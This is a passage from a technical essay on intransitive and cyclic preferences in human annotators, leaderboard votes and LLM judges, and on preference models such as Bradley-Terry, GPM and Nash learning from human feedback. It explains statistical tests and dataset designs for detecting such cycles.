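| Wednesday | B, C, A |
| Friday | C, A, B |

Over many weeks the professor picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. These rates violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though distances can't form a cycle. An annotator who values detail on some days and brevity on others could produce the same rates.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore recommend a different condition, the triangle inequality. In any strict order of A, B and C, at least one and at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" are true. However often a person changes orders, the three choice probabilities must then satisfy

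$$1 \le P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2$$

The professor's sum is exactly 2. A second professor in the example has rates of 90%, 90% and 30%, which add up to 2.1. No mixture of orders can produce these rates, even though they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

Tversky's data look less striking by this standard. Six of his eight participants broke at least one triangle inequality, but only one did so significantly, and a second was on the borderline with a p-value of 0.05. The first participant's largest sum was 2.15, and such a small excess could easily be chance. Iverson and Falmagne had already found in 1985 that Tversky's original significance test used the wrong distribution, and that only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity survived the correct one. (A later Bayesian analysis again favored Tversky's conclusion, but it did not consider people who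 move between orders.)

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student judged three sets of five gambles, with 20 repeats of every pair. One set was Tversky's, with prizes adjusted for inflation. Of the 54 sets of choices, 18 broke a triangle inequality and two did so significantly, both from the same student. The raw count of cycles would have been misleading, because that student had 29 cycles among 200 triads in one set, while another student had 49 and satisfied every inequality.

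The triangle inequality is a lenient test of any one triad. If the annotator who overlooks single errors also slipped on a third of all choices, the three rates would each be two-thirds and their sum would be 2, the most the inequality allows. In simulations, the statistical test rejected about 77% of alternatives drawn at random from outside the permitted range. Its power against mild cycles like those Tversky predicted could be lower.

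### Birnbaum's objections and the replies

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for cycles is weak but disputes the method, because choice rates don't show which choices were made together. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A in 66% of rounds, and makes the opposite choices in the other 34%. Every round is cyclic, but the three rates sum to 1.98, so the person passes the test for transitivity, which allows sums up to 2.

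The condition also doesn't account for mistaken choices. The second professor's rates of 90%, 90% and 30% are exactly those of Birnbaum's error-prone person with a fixed order of preference. Testing the triangle inequality therefore can't prove that someone's preferences cycle or that they are transitive.

Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, extends the calculation that Lichtenstein and Slovic used for preference reversals. It assumes that a person has fixed preferences within a short session and makes independent errors. Each choice appears twice per session. If e is the error rate for that choice, the two answers differ with probability

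$$2e(1-e)$$

so 18% reversals imply an error rate of 10%. With an error rate for every pair, a researcher can estimate how many of the observed cycles are real.

*Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) applied this approach to Tversky's gambles with hundreds of participants. Very few people repeated a cyclic pattern, though slightly more did when the chance of winning was shown only as a pie chart. Birnbaum cites an estimate that 1% of participants were truly intransitive for one set of three gambles.

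The other dispute is over whether a person's repeated choices are independent. Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical test treats the 20 repeats of a choice as independent draws with constant probabilities. Birnbaum found that 15 of their 18 students chose more similarly in rounds close together than in rounds far apart, which suggests that the students' preferences drifted.

In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) answered with a test that counts how often a person changes their choice from one presentation of a pair to the next. Only about 3% of 540 tests were significant, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. They also criticized Birnbaum's other tests of independence, because the false-alarm rates were unknown and no student failed on all three sets of gambles.

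However, counting switches is a weak way to detect slow drift. If a student's probability of choosing one gamble fell steadily from 90% to 10% over 20 presentations, we would expect about 7.5 switches, compared with about 9.5 if the probability stayed at 50%. That difference is less than one standard error. Birnbaum's 2021 experiment gives stronger evidence. It presented each choice 60 times over 30 sessions, and 21 of 22 participants changed their answers more often between sessions that were further apart.

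Drift partly supports both sides, because it undermines the assumption of independent draws but fits the idea that people move between transitive orders. Cha and colleagues point out that the triangle inequality itself doesn't require constant probabilities, though the statistical test does.

### How often people really cycle

Cycles on Tversky's gambles are rare among people who were not selected for showing them. The strongest candidate for a real cycle in the newer data is a student who cycled among four of the five gambles in 12 of 20 rounds. Birnbaum calculated that a transitive chooser would do this less than 1% of the time, but noted that there were five ways to pick four gambles, which makes it more likely that one set would show such a pattern by chance. When Cha and colleagues dropped the first four presentations of each pair, the same student's violation of the triangle inequalities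 became statistically significant.

Other gambles produce more cycles. In Birnbaum's 2021 experiment, 7 of the 22 participants showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. The study that inspired its design included three gambles, each with three equally likely prizes: £15, £15 and £3 for the first, £10 every time for the second, and £27, £5 and £5 for the third. The first has a two-thirds chance of paying more than the second, the second has a two-thirds chance of paying more than the third, and the third has a five-ninths chance of paying more than the first. Anyone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore cycle. But cycles in the opposite direction were more common in that study, so this rule can't explain most of the cycles. Still, an annotator who picks whichever answer is better on more criteria can cycle in a way similar to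 someone following the rule.

The lexicographic semiorder has fared worst in tests. A person who compares one attribute at a time should ignore a chance that both gambles share. In one of Birnbaum and Gutierrez's comparisons, the first gamble paid $4.25 or $3.25 and the second paid $7.25 or $1.25, with the same chance of the higher prize in both. When that chance was 5%, 95% of people preferred the first gamble, but when it was 95%, 7% did. Birnbaum suspects that Tversky's cycles were real for a minority of people and came from discs that looked identical.

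It isn't clear how far this applies to model answers, which have many more attributes than the two or three of a gamble. Amidei notes that an annotator with a vague criterion may judge two pairs on grammar and the third on fluency, and he doesn't count the resulting cycle as inconsistency. Tversky's experiment with college applicants is closer to judging answers than the gambles are, but Regenwetter and colleagues couldn't reanalyze it because it had too few repeats.

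For a reward model, the choice rates matter more than the psychological explanation for them. A single score per answer can match the majority choice on every pair only if weak stochastic transitivity holds, so three scores cannot represent the choices of either the professor who moves between buildings or someone who truly cycles.

### Testing in favor of transitivity

Most tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis and look for evidence against it, so a small or noisy dataset will usually pass. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead uses the null hypothesis that weak stochastic transitivity fails, so rejecting the null is evidence that the choices form an order.

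Suppose annotators compare each pair of three answers n times. Take the observed rates around the loop, for A over B, B over C and C over A. A cycle requires all three rates to lie on the same side of one half. For each rate x, the evidence that it differs from one half is

$$D(x) = 2n\big[x\ln(2x) + (1-x)\ln(2(1-x))\big]$$

The test statistic is the smaller of two sums of D, one over the rates above one half and the other over the rates below it. At the 5% level, a statistic above 4.23 supports transitivity.

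For example, suppose that in 15 comparisons per pair, annotators choose A over B 11 times, B over C 11 times and C over A twice. The sum is 6.8 for the proportions above one half and 9.0 for the proportion below. The statistic is the smaller sum, 6.8, which supports transitivity. If annotators had chosen A over B and B over C only 10 times each, the statistic would be 3.4, too small to support transitivity. With more than three answers, the statistic is the lowest value among all triads. Toyoda proves that the same cutoff still works in large samples, however many answers there are.

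The number of repeats depends on how close the answers are. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, an 80% chance of confirming transitivity in one triad requires roughly these numbers:

| A over B, and B over C | Comparisons per pair | Total for the triad |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15 | 45 |
| 60% | 100 | 300 |
| 55% | 400 | 1,200 |

Toyoda's simulations used 100 to 900 comparisons per pair. The test requires independent comparisons and the same number for every pair, and how to extend it to sparse data is still an open question. It also can't confirm that three equally good answers are transitive, because their true rates lie on the boundary between the transitive and cyclic cases.

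### What preference datasets would need

Applying these tests to one person's preferences requires a dataset in which the same annotator compares every pair among at least three answers to the same prompt, many times over. The usual format of one pair per prompt contains no triads, and the several labels per pair in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref come from different people. Rankings, such as those behind InstructGPT, cover several answers but can't reveal a cycle, because annotators must put the answers in order. Sampling the pairs helps little, because comparing a random tenth of them completes only one triad in a thousand.

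Since annotators remember the answers, a practical study would use many triads and few repeats. It could use 500 prompts with three answers each and have one annotator per prompt judge all three pairs on one day and again a week later, for a total of 3,000 comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model with independent choices, the same cycle would appear both times in at most 3.1% of triads, or about 16 of the 500. An annotator who follows a cyclic rule but departs from it on 10% of choices would repeat the cycle in 53% of the triads where the rule produces one.

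Many more than 16 repeated cycles would be strong evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, but an annotator with transitive preferences could still produce them by often making errors on particular pairs. Showing each pair twice on the same day would let the developer estimate those error rates and check whether errors alone could explain the cycles.

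## Cycles in pooled votes and models that can represent them

Majority votes can form a cycle even if every voter ranks the options consistently. Ramon Llull noticed this in the thirteenth century when he wrote about church elections, as Chawla, Thompson and Young recount in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). The Marquis de Condorcet later formalized it as what is now called the Condorcet paradox. Suppose three annotators rank three replies to the user who wants a running routine.

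| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | A question about goals | A complete plan | A few tips |
| Experienced runner | A complete plan | A few tips | A question about goals |
| Busy parent | A few tips | A question about goals | A complete plan |

Two of the three annotators prefer the question to the plan, two prefer the plan to the tips, and two prefer the tips to the question. Even if all three repeated their choices exactly next week, the majority would still cycle. The professor who moves between three buildings produces the same rates, so pooled votes can't show whether one person's preference order changes or several people hold different orders.

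### A cycle that looks like indifference

Suppose a large pool of annotators compares answers A, B and C, with equally many votes on each pair. 60% choose A over B, 60% choose B over C, and 60% choose C over A. (This happens if 80% of people are spread evenly over three rotating orders like those in the table, and the other 20% over the three reverse orders.)

As with the annotator who cycles between accuracy and length, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, because each wins half of its comparisons. It therefore predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if the annotators had chosen at random.

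The mistake is hard to see in the training loss, which is 0.693 per vote with equal scores and would fall only to 0.673 if the model predicted the true rates. Reinforcement learning on equal rewards then keeps the reference model's odds among the three answers. That is sensible if voters are indifferent, but here it ignores a clear majority on each of the three pairs.

If some pairs are compared less often than others, the cycle can look like a ranking instead. Suppose C and A are compared only a tenth as often as the other pairs. The fit then puts A about 0.30 above B and B about 0.30 above C. It predicts that A beats C 65% of the time, although C wins 60% of their comparisons. To detect the cycle, a developer has to check each pair's win rate separately, and distinguishing 60% from 50% takes about 194 votes per pair.

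### Cycles in leaderboard votes

In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) checked seven tables of win rates between models. Four come from Arena's leaderboards, one from an older set of Arena conversations, and two from TigerLab, which collects votes on generated images and videos.

| Votes | Weak stochastic transitivity | Example of a cycle | Votes per pair |
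|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Holds | – | Not stated |
| Arena, search | Holds | – | Not stated |
| Arena, vision | Fails | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not stated |
| Arena, image generation | Fails | Three anonymized models | Not stated |
| Older Arena conversations | Fails | RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B, GPT4All-13B-Snoozy | At least one |
| TigerLab, video generation | Fails | AnimateDiff, VideoCrafter2, T2V-Turbo | At least one |
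| TigerLab, image generation | Holds | – | At least one |

The missing vote counts matter because the win rates in the image-generation cycle are only 52%, 52% and 51%. It takes about 2,400 votes for the 95% interval around a 52% win rate to exclude one half, and about 9,600 votes for a 51% win rate. The models in this cycle belong to a group of four that all beat each other between 48% and 52% of the time. Four models form four triads, and coin flips produce a cycle in a quarter of triads, so we would expect one cycle on average by chance alone. The three older or smaller datasets provide even weaker evidence, because a pair with a single vote has a win rate of 0% or 100%.

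The tables without cycles don't prove that an order exists, either. That would take a test like the one Toyoda proposes.

All seven tables have a Condorcet winner, a model that beats every other model in more than half of their comparisons. In Arena's image data, the winner beats each rival 60–74% of the time, so the cycle among lower-ranked models doesn't affect which model is best. The top models on a leaderboard can be much closer. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) changed the top-ranked model on Arena by removing 0.003% of the votes.

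Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Inclusion Arena*, compare Arena with a leaderboard of their own, which collects votes inside two apps. They give each model two numbers, u and v, and fit

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(u_A v_B - v_A u_B)$$

If every v is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The fitted values of v are close to 1 for Inclusion Arena and more spread out for Arena. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that votes in real apps are more transitive. They kept only pairs with more than 2,000 comparisons, so each win rate has a standard error of at most about 1.1 percentage points.

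The comparison is suggestive at best, because it rests on two plots without a statistical test and the two leaderboards cover different models. One app also supplied 98% of Inclusion Arena's 501,003 comparisons. Some of these come from users who picked the best of three answers, and a single such pick can't produce a cycle. A spread in v also doesn't imply cycles. If every v is positive, A beats B more than half the time exactly when u_A/v_A is larger than u_B/v_B, so all the models fall in a single order. The spread then shows only that the votes depart from the Bradley-Terry product rule.

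### Models can cycle when answers don't

Leaderboard win rates pool thousands of prompts, while a reward model scores answers to one prompt at a time. Suppose everybody agrees on how to rank three models' answers to every prompt, but the ranking depends on the subject. From best to worst, it is A, B, C for coding, B, C, A for essays, and C, A, B for recipes. If the subjects are equally common, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of contests. A reward model can still represent the preferences on every prompt perfectly, despite this cycle, because it scores the answers to each prompt separately.

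Pooling votes can also hide cycles. If answers cycle in one direction on some prompts and in the opposite direction on others, the cycles cancel and the leaderboard looks orderly.

Arena's votes can't distinguish these cases because each visitor sees only two answers to a prompt. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) also analyzes votes without voter identities, and one person may have cast several of them. The leaderboard cycles are therefore indirect evidence about reward models. Direct evidence would require votes on all three pairs among three answers to the same prompt, from enough people to estimate how often one answer is preferred to the other in each pair.

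### Cycles among model judges

Model judges are cheap enough to compare every pair of answers to each prompt. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models judge answers from sets of three chatbots, presenting each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% of prompts when the chatbots clearly differed in quality and on 8.5% when they were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21–23% in both cases, close to the 25% expected from random verdicts.

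Much of this comes from position bias, a tendency to favor whichever answer appears first or second. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, it affected at least one comparison on more than 96% of prompts. GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even on prompts where the order didn't affect its verdicts. When Xu and colleagues averaged over all prompts, they found no outright cycles among 20 chatbots. Allowing the judge to declare ties made cycles more common.

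Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested language models as judges of long answers to questions that call for an explanation in *LFQA-HP-1M*. The rate of transitivity violations was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These rates are hard to interpret without a measure of how close the answers were, because close answers produce cycles by chance.

Chawla and colleagues dealt with this problem by repeating comparisons. They asked seven open-weight models to choose between items in four sets of 50, including jokes, moral dilemmas and the populations of US cities. In nearly every case, the choice rates violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than could be explained by a model that gives each item a single score and assumes constant noise. This happened even when the wording and order of the question stayed fixed. A mixture of several consistent orders often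 predicted held-out choices better than a single order did.

They suggest that a language model contains many perspectives, like a parliament, because its training text has many authors. This is plausible for moral dilemmas, but an odd explanation for inconsistent answers about which of two cities is larger. Their test also detects any violation of strong transitivity, even when there is no cycle. Such violations can arise when some items are easier to compare than others.

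### How likely cycles are in theory

Assuming no exact ties, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that scores can at least match the direction of every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. They also prove that any cycle longer than three contains a cycle of three, so a developer needs to check only triads.

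They then estimate how often cycles occur. In their simplest case, each annotator independently draws one of the possible orders at random, with equal probability. Three annotators who rank three answers have 216 possible combinations of orders, and 12 of these produce a majority cycle, or 5.6%. With at least three annotators and n answers, the probability of a cycle somewhere is at least

$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

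for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. The same form of bound holds if annotators draw their orders from Luce's model, in which better answers tend to come first, provided the ratio between the largest and smallest values stays bounded.

Real annotators' rankings aren't uniformly random. Two people with such rankings would agree on half of all pairs on average, whereas annotators who must pick a winner usually agree on 60–80%. The assumption that each annotator has a strict order also fails for anyone who is nearly indifferent between options.

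Luce's version is more realistic, but it changes what the theorem means. If everyone draws an order from the same Luce model, the population's choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model, so they contain no cycle. The cycles in the theorem come from taking the majority vote of a fixed number of annotators. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a majority of three annotators will prefer B 35% of the time, but a majority of 101 will do so only about 2% of the time. With many answers and few annotators, some of these sampling errors are bound to form a cycle, and it isn't a mistake for a reward model to smooth them out.

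Stable camps, such as the beginner, the runner and the parent, violate Luce's assumption and can produce real cycles, but they don't always. If answers differed only in length and everybody preferred the answer closest to their own ideal length, majorities could not cycle, however much the ideals differed. Cycles need at least two qualities that people weigh differently. Chatbot answers certainly have these, but the theorem doesn't show how often the weights combine to produce a cycle.

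### Comparing two answers directly

The simplest model that can represent a cycle takes the prompt and both answers together as input and outputs a choice probability. Because it doesn't score each answer separately, it can learn a probability of 60% for each pair in the example. The number of model runs grows quickly with the number of answers. Choosing the best of 64 answers takes 64 runs with an ordinary reward model and 2,016 with a pairwise model that compares every pair, even if each pair is presented in only one order.

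The general preference model (GPM) avoids most of this cost. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads the prompt and one answer, and outputs a vector **v**, a list of 2d numbers, where d is a size that the developer chooses.
2. A matrix W combines the vectors of two answers into a preference score:

$$s(A,B) = \mathbf{v}_A^{\top} W\, \mathbf{v}_B, \qquad W^{\top} = -W$$

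3. The logistic function turns this score into a choice probability.

The condition on W, called skew-symmetry, guarantees that s(B, A) = −s(A, B), so the probabilities of the two choices add up to 1. The model processes each answer only once, and the multiplication afterwards takes little compute.

With two numbers per answer, the formula is the one Inclusion Arena used. If all the vectors have the same length, they are points on a circle, and the score is proportional to the sine of the angle from A to B. An answer beats every answer that lies less than half a turn ahead of it. To represent the 60% cycle, the model places the three answers a third of a turn apart and scales the score to 0.405, the log-odds of 60%.

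The circle cannot represent a fourth answer that beats all three. The three would have to lie within half a turn ahead of it, but three answers that cycle are spread too widely for that. Huang and colleagues prove that a GPM needs more than two dimensions to represent a cycle together with an answer that beats everything in it. For any fixed number of dimensions, there is still some larger cycle that the model cannot represent. Gharat and colleagues found a winner above a cycle in four of their seven tables, though those cycles may not be real.

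GPM has performed poorly on human votes so far. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) fitted both GPM and the blade-chest model, an older method that can also represent cycles, to Arena's public log of 1.8 million votes. Neither predicted held-out votes noticeably better than plain Bradley-Terry scores.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A preference model with no single score per answer needs a different training objective, because there is no reward to maximize. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, treats training as a game between two language models. Each tries to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. The solution is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

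$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that an annotator prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′. (In practice the objective also penalizes distance from the reference model.)

In the 60% example, let p_A, p_B and p_C be the shares of the time that the model gives each answer. Its chance of winning depends on what the opponent does:

| Opponent always gives | The model's chance of winning |
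|---|---|
| A | 0.5 + 0.1(p_C − p_B) |
| B | 0.5 + 0.1(p_A − p_C) |
| C | 0.5 + 0.1(p_B − p_A) |

The game is symmetric, so the best policy's expected win rate never falls below 0.5 against any answer. If p_A, p_B and p_C are the probabilities that the policy gives each answer, this requires p_C ≥ p_B, p_A ≥ p_C and p_B ≥ p_A. All three must therefore be equal, so the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. A model that always gives A would lose to C in 60% of comparisons.

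Equal Bradley-Terry rewards lead to the same mixture if the reference model gives the answers equally often. If the reference model gives A 80% of the time and the others 10% each, training on equal rewards does not change those shares, and annotators would prefer C to the resulting model's answer 57% of the time.

The methods differ more when the cycle is uneven. Suppose C beats A 80% of the time and the other two win rates stay at 60%. In equilibrium, each answer's share is proportional to how far the win rate between the other two exceeds 50%, so A and C each get 20% and B gets 60%. A Bradley-Terry model ranks C first because it has the most wins. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning would always produce C, although 60% of annotators prefer B to C.

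Liu and colleagues prove that, without exact ties, the equilibrium always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one, and mixes answers only if there isn't. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with 51–53% of the vote, so the trained model would always give the fourth. Their argument that Nash learning preserves minority preferences therefore depends on Condorcet winners being rare. They prove that winners become rare as the number of answers grows, but the proof uses the same assumptions about random orders.

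A mixture also only partly resolves disagreement. If a model picks at random among the favorite replies of the beginner, the runner and the parent, each gets their first choice a third of the time. On average, they do no better than with a model that always gives the same reply. If the model's replies depended on who was asking, each could get their first choice every time.

### Separating the order from the cycle

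Huang and colleagues add an ordinary reward to GPM so that the model no longer has to express a general order through angles. Their hybrid reward-cyclic model scores a pair as

$$s(A,B) = \underbrace{r(A) - r(B)}_{\text{transitive part}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{v}_A^{\top} W\, \mathbf{v}_B}_{\text{cyclic part}}$$

The split relies on a theorem from game theory that any table of preference scores divides in exactly one way into differences between rewards and a cyclic part, in which each answer's advantages and disadvantages cancel out. For three answers, the cyclic part is the average of the log-odds around the loop. In the 60% example, the rewards are all equal and the cyclic part is 0.405 on every pair. The model can also represent an answer that beats every answer in the cycle by giving it a high enough reward.

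In training, one language model produces both the reward and the vector, and another component uses the prompt to set the strength of the cyclic part. Huang and colleagues also propose a version of game-based training called dynamic self-play preference optimization. It starts with the transitive part and gradually adds the cyclic one, because they reason that the model should learn general quality before finer distinctions.

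On artificial data with both an order and cycles, the hybrid learned faster than GPM and was more accurate. It also beat Bradley-Terry and GPM on RewardBench 2, where Huang and colleagues highlight a 1.23% improvement with the small model Gemma-2B-it. The language model trained with the new method reached a length-corrected win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard. Both were well above the win rates from an earlier self-play method that used Bradley-Terry or GPM preferences.

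These gains don't establish that human preferences cycle. RewardBench 2 tests whether a model ranks known good answers above bad ones, which a single score can do. The extra parameters may therefore have helped for some reason other than representing cycles. The two win rates reflect changes to both the preference model and the training method, and they come from model judges, which produce cycles of their own.

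### Noise and context effects

A cyclic component fits anything that a single score can't, including random error. Suppose three answers are equally good and each pair gets ten votes. Chance alone gives the estimated cyclic part a standard deviation of about 0.37, nearly as large as the 0.405 of the 60% cycle. With 100 votes per pair, the standard deviation falls to 0.12. With one vote on one pair per prompt, the estimate of the cyclic part has to come entirely from other prompts.

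Context effects are harder to rule out because more votes don't remove them. Bakshi and colleagues tested whether people tell near-copies apart more decisively than Bradley-Terry scores imply, as in Savage's story of the two bicycles. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes that had a winner, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%. To measure the effect in general, Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the score margin by a factor that depends on how closely two models are related.

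| Relation between the two models | Factor, with ties left out | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 |
| Other models from the same company | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 |
| Unrelated | 1 (by definition) | – |

Counting ties as half wins lowers the factors to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06, all still above 1. The effect has the same direction in a smaller set of votes from 2025, where the similarity of the answers' wording predicts it well.

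Multiplying a margin by a positive factor never changes which side is ahead, so this effect can't create a cycle. But part of it would show up as cyclic in the hybrid model. Suppose A and B are versions of one model, with scores of 1 and 0.5, and C is an unrelated model with a score of 0. Without the effect, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The cyclic part is their average, which is zero. A factor of 1.37 on the first pair raises its log-odds to 0.685 and the cyclic part to 0.06, although everyone would still rank the three A, B, C.

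Bakshi and colleagues' own correction adds four to six parameters and predicted held-out Arena votes better than models with hundreds of parameters, mostly because it handled ties better. Their results concern whole models and, as they point out, don't show that reward models for single answers have the same problem.

To test a cyclic reward model on single answers, a developer could take three answers to each of a few hundred prompts, collect votes on all three pairs, and keep those votes out of training. The developer could then compare the cyclic model's predictions of these votes with those of a model that has one score per answer and a noise level that depends on how similar the two answers are. If the cyclic model predicts the votes no better, its extra component has probably learned noise or similarity. If it predicts them better, the developer should check whether the gain comes from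 triads in which the majority preference cycles.
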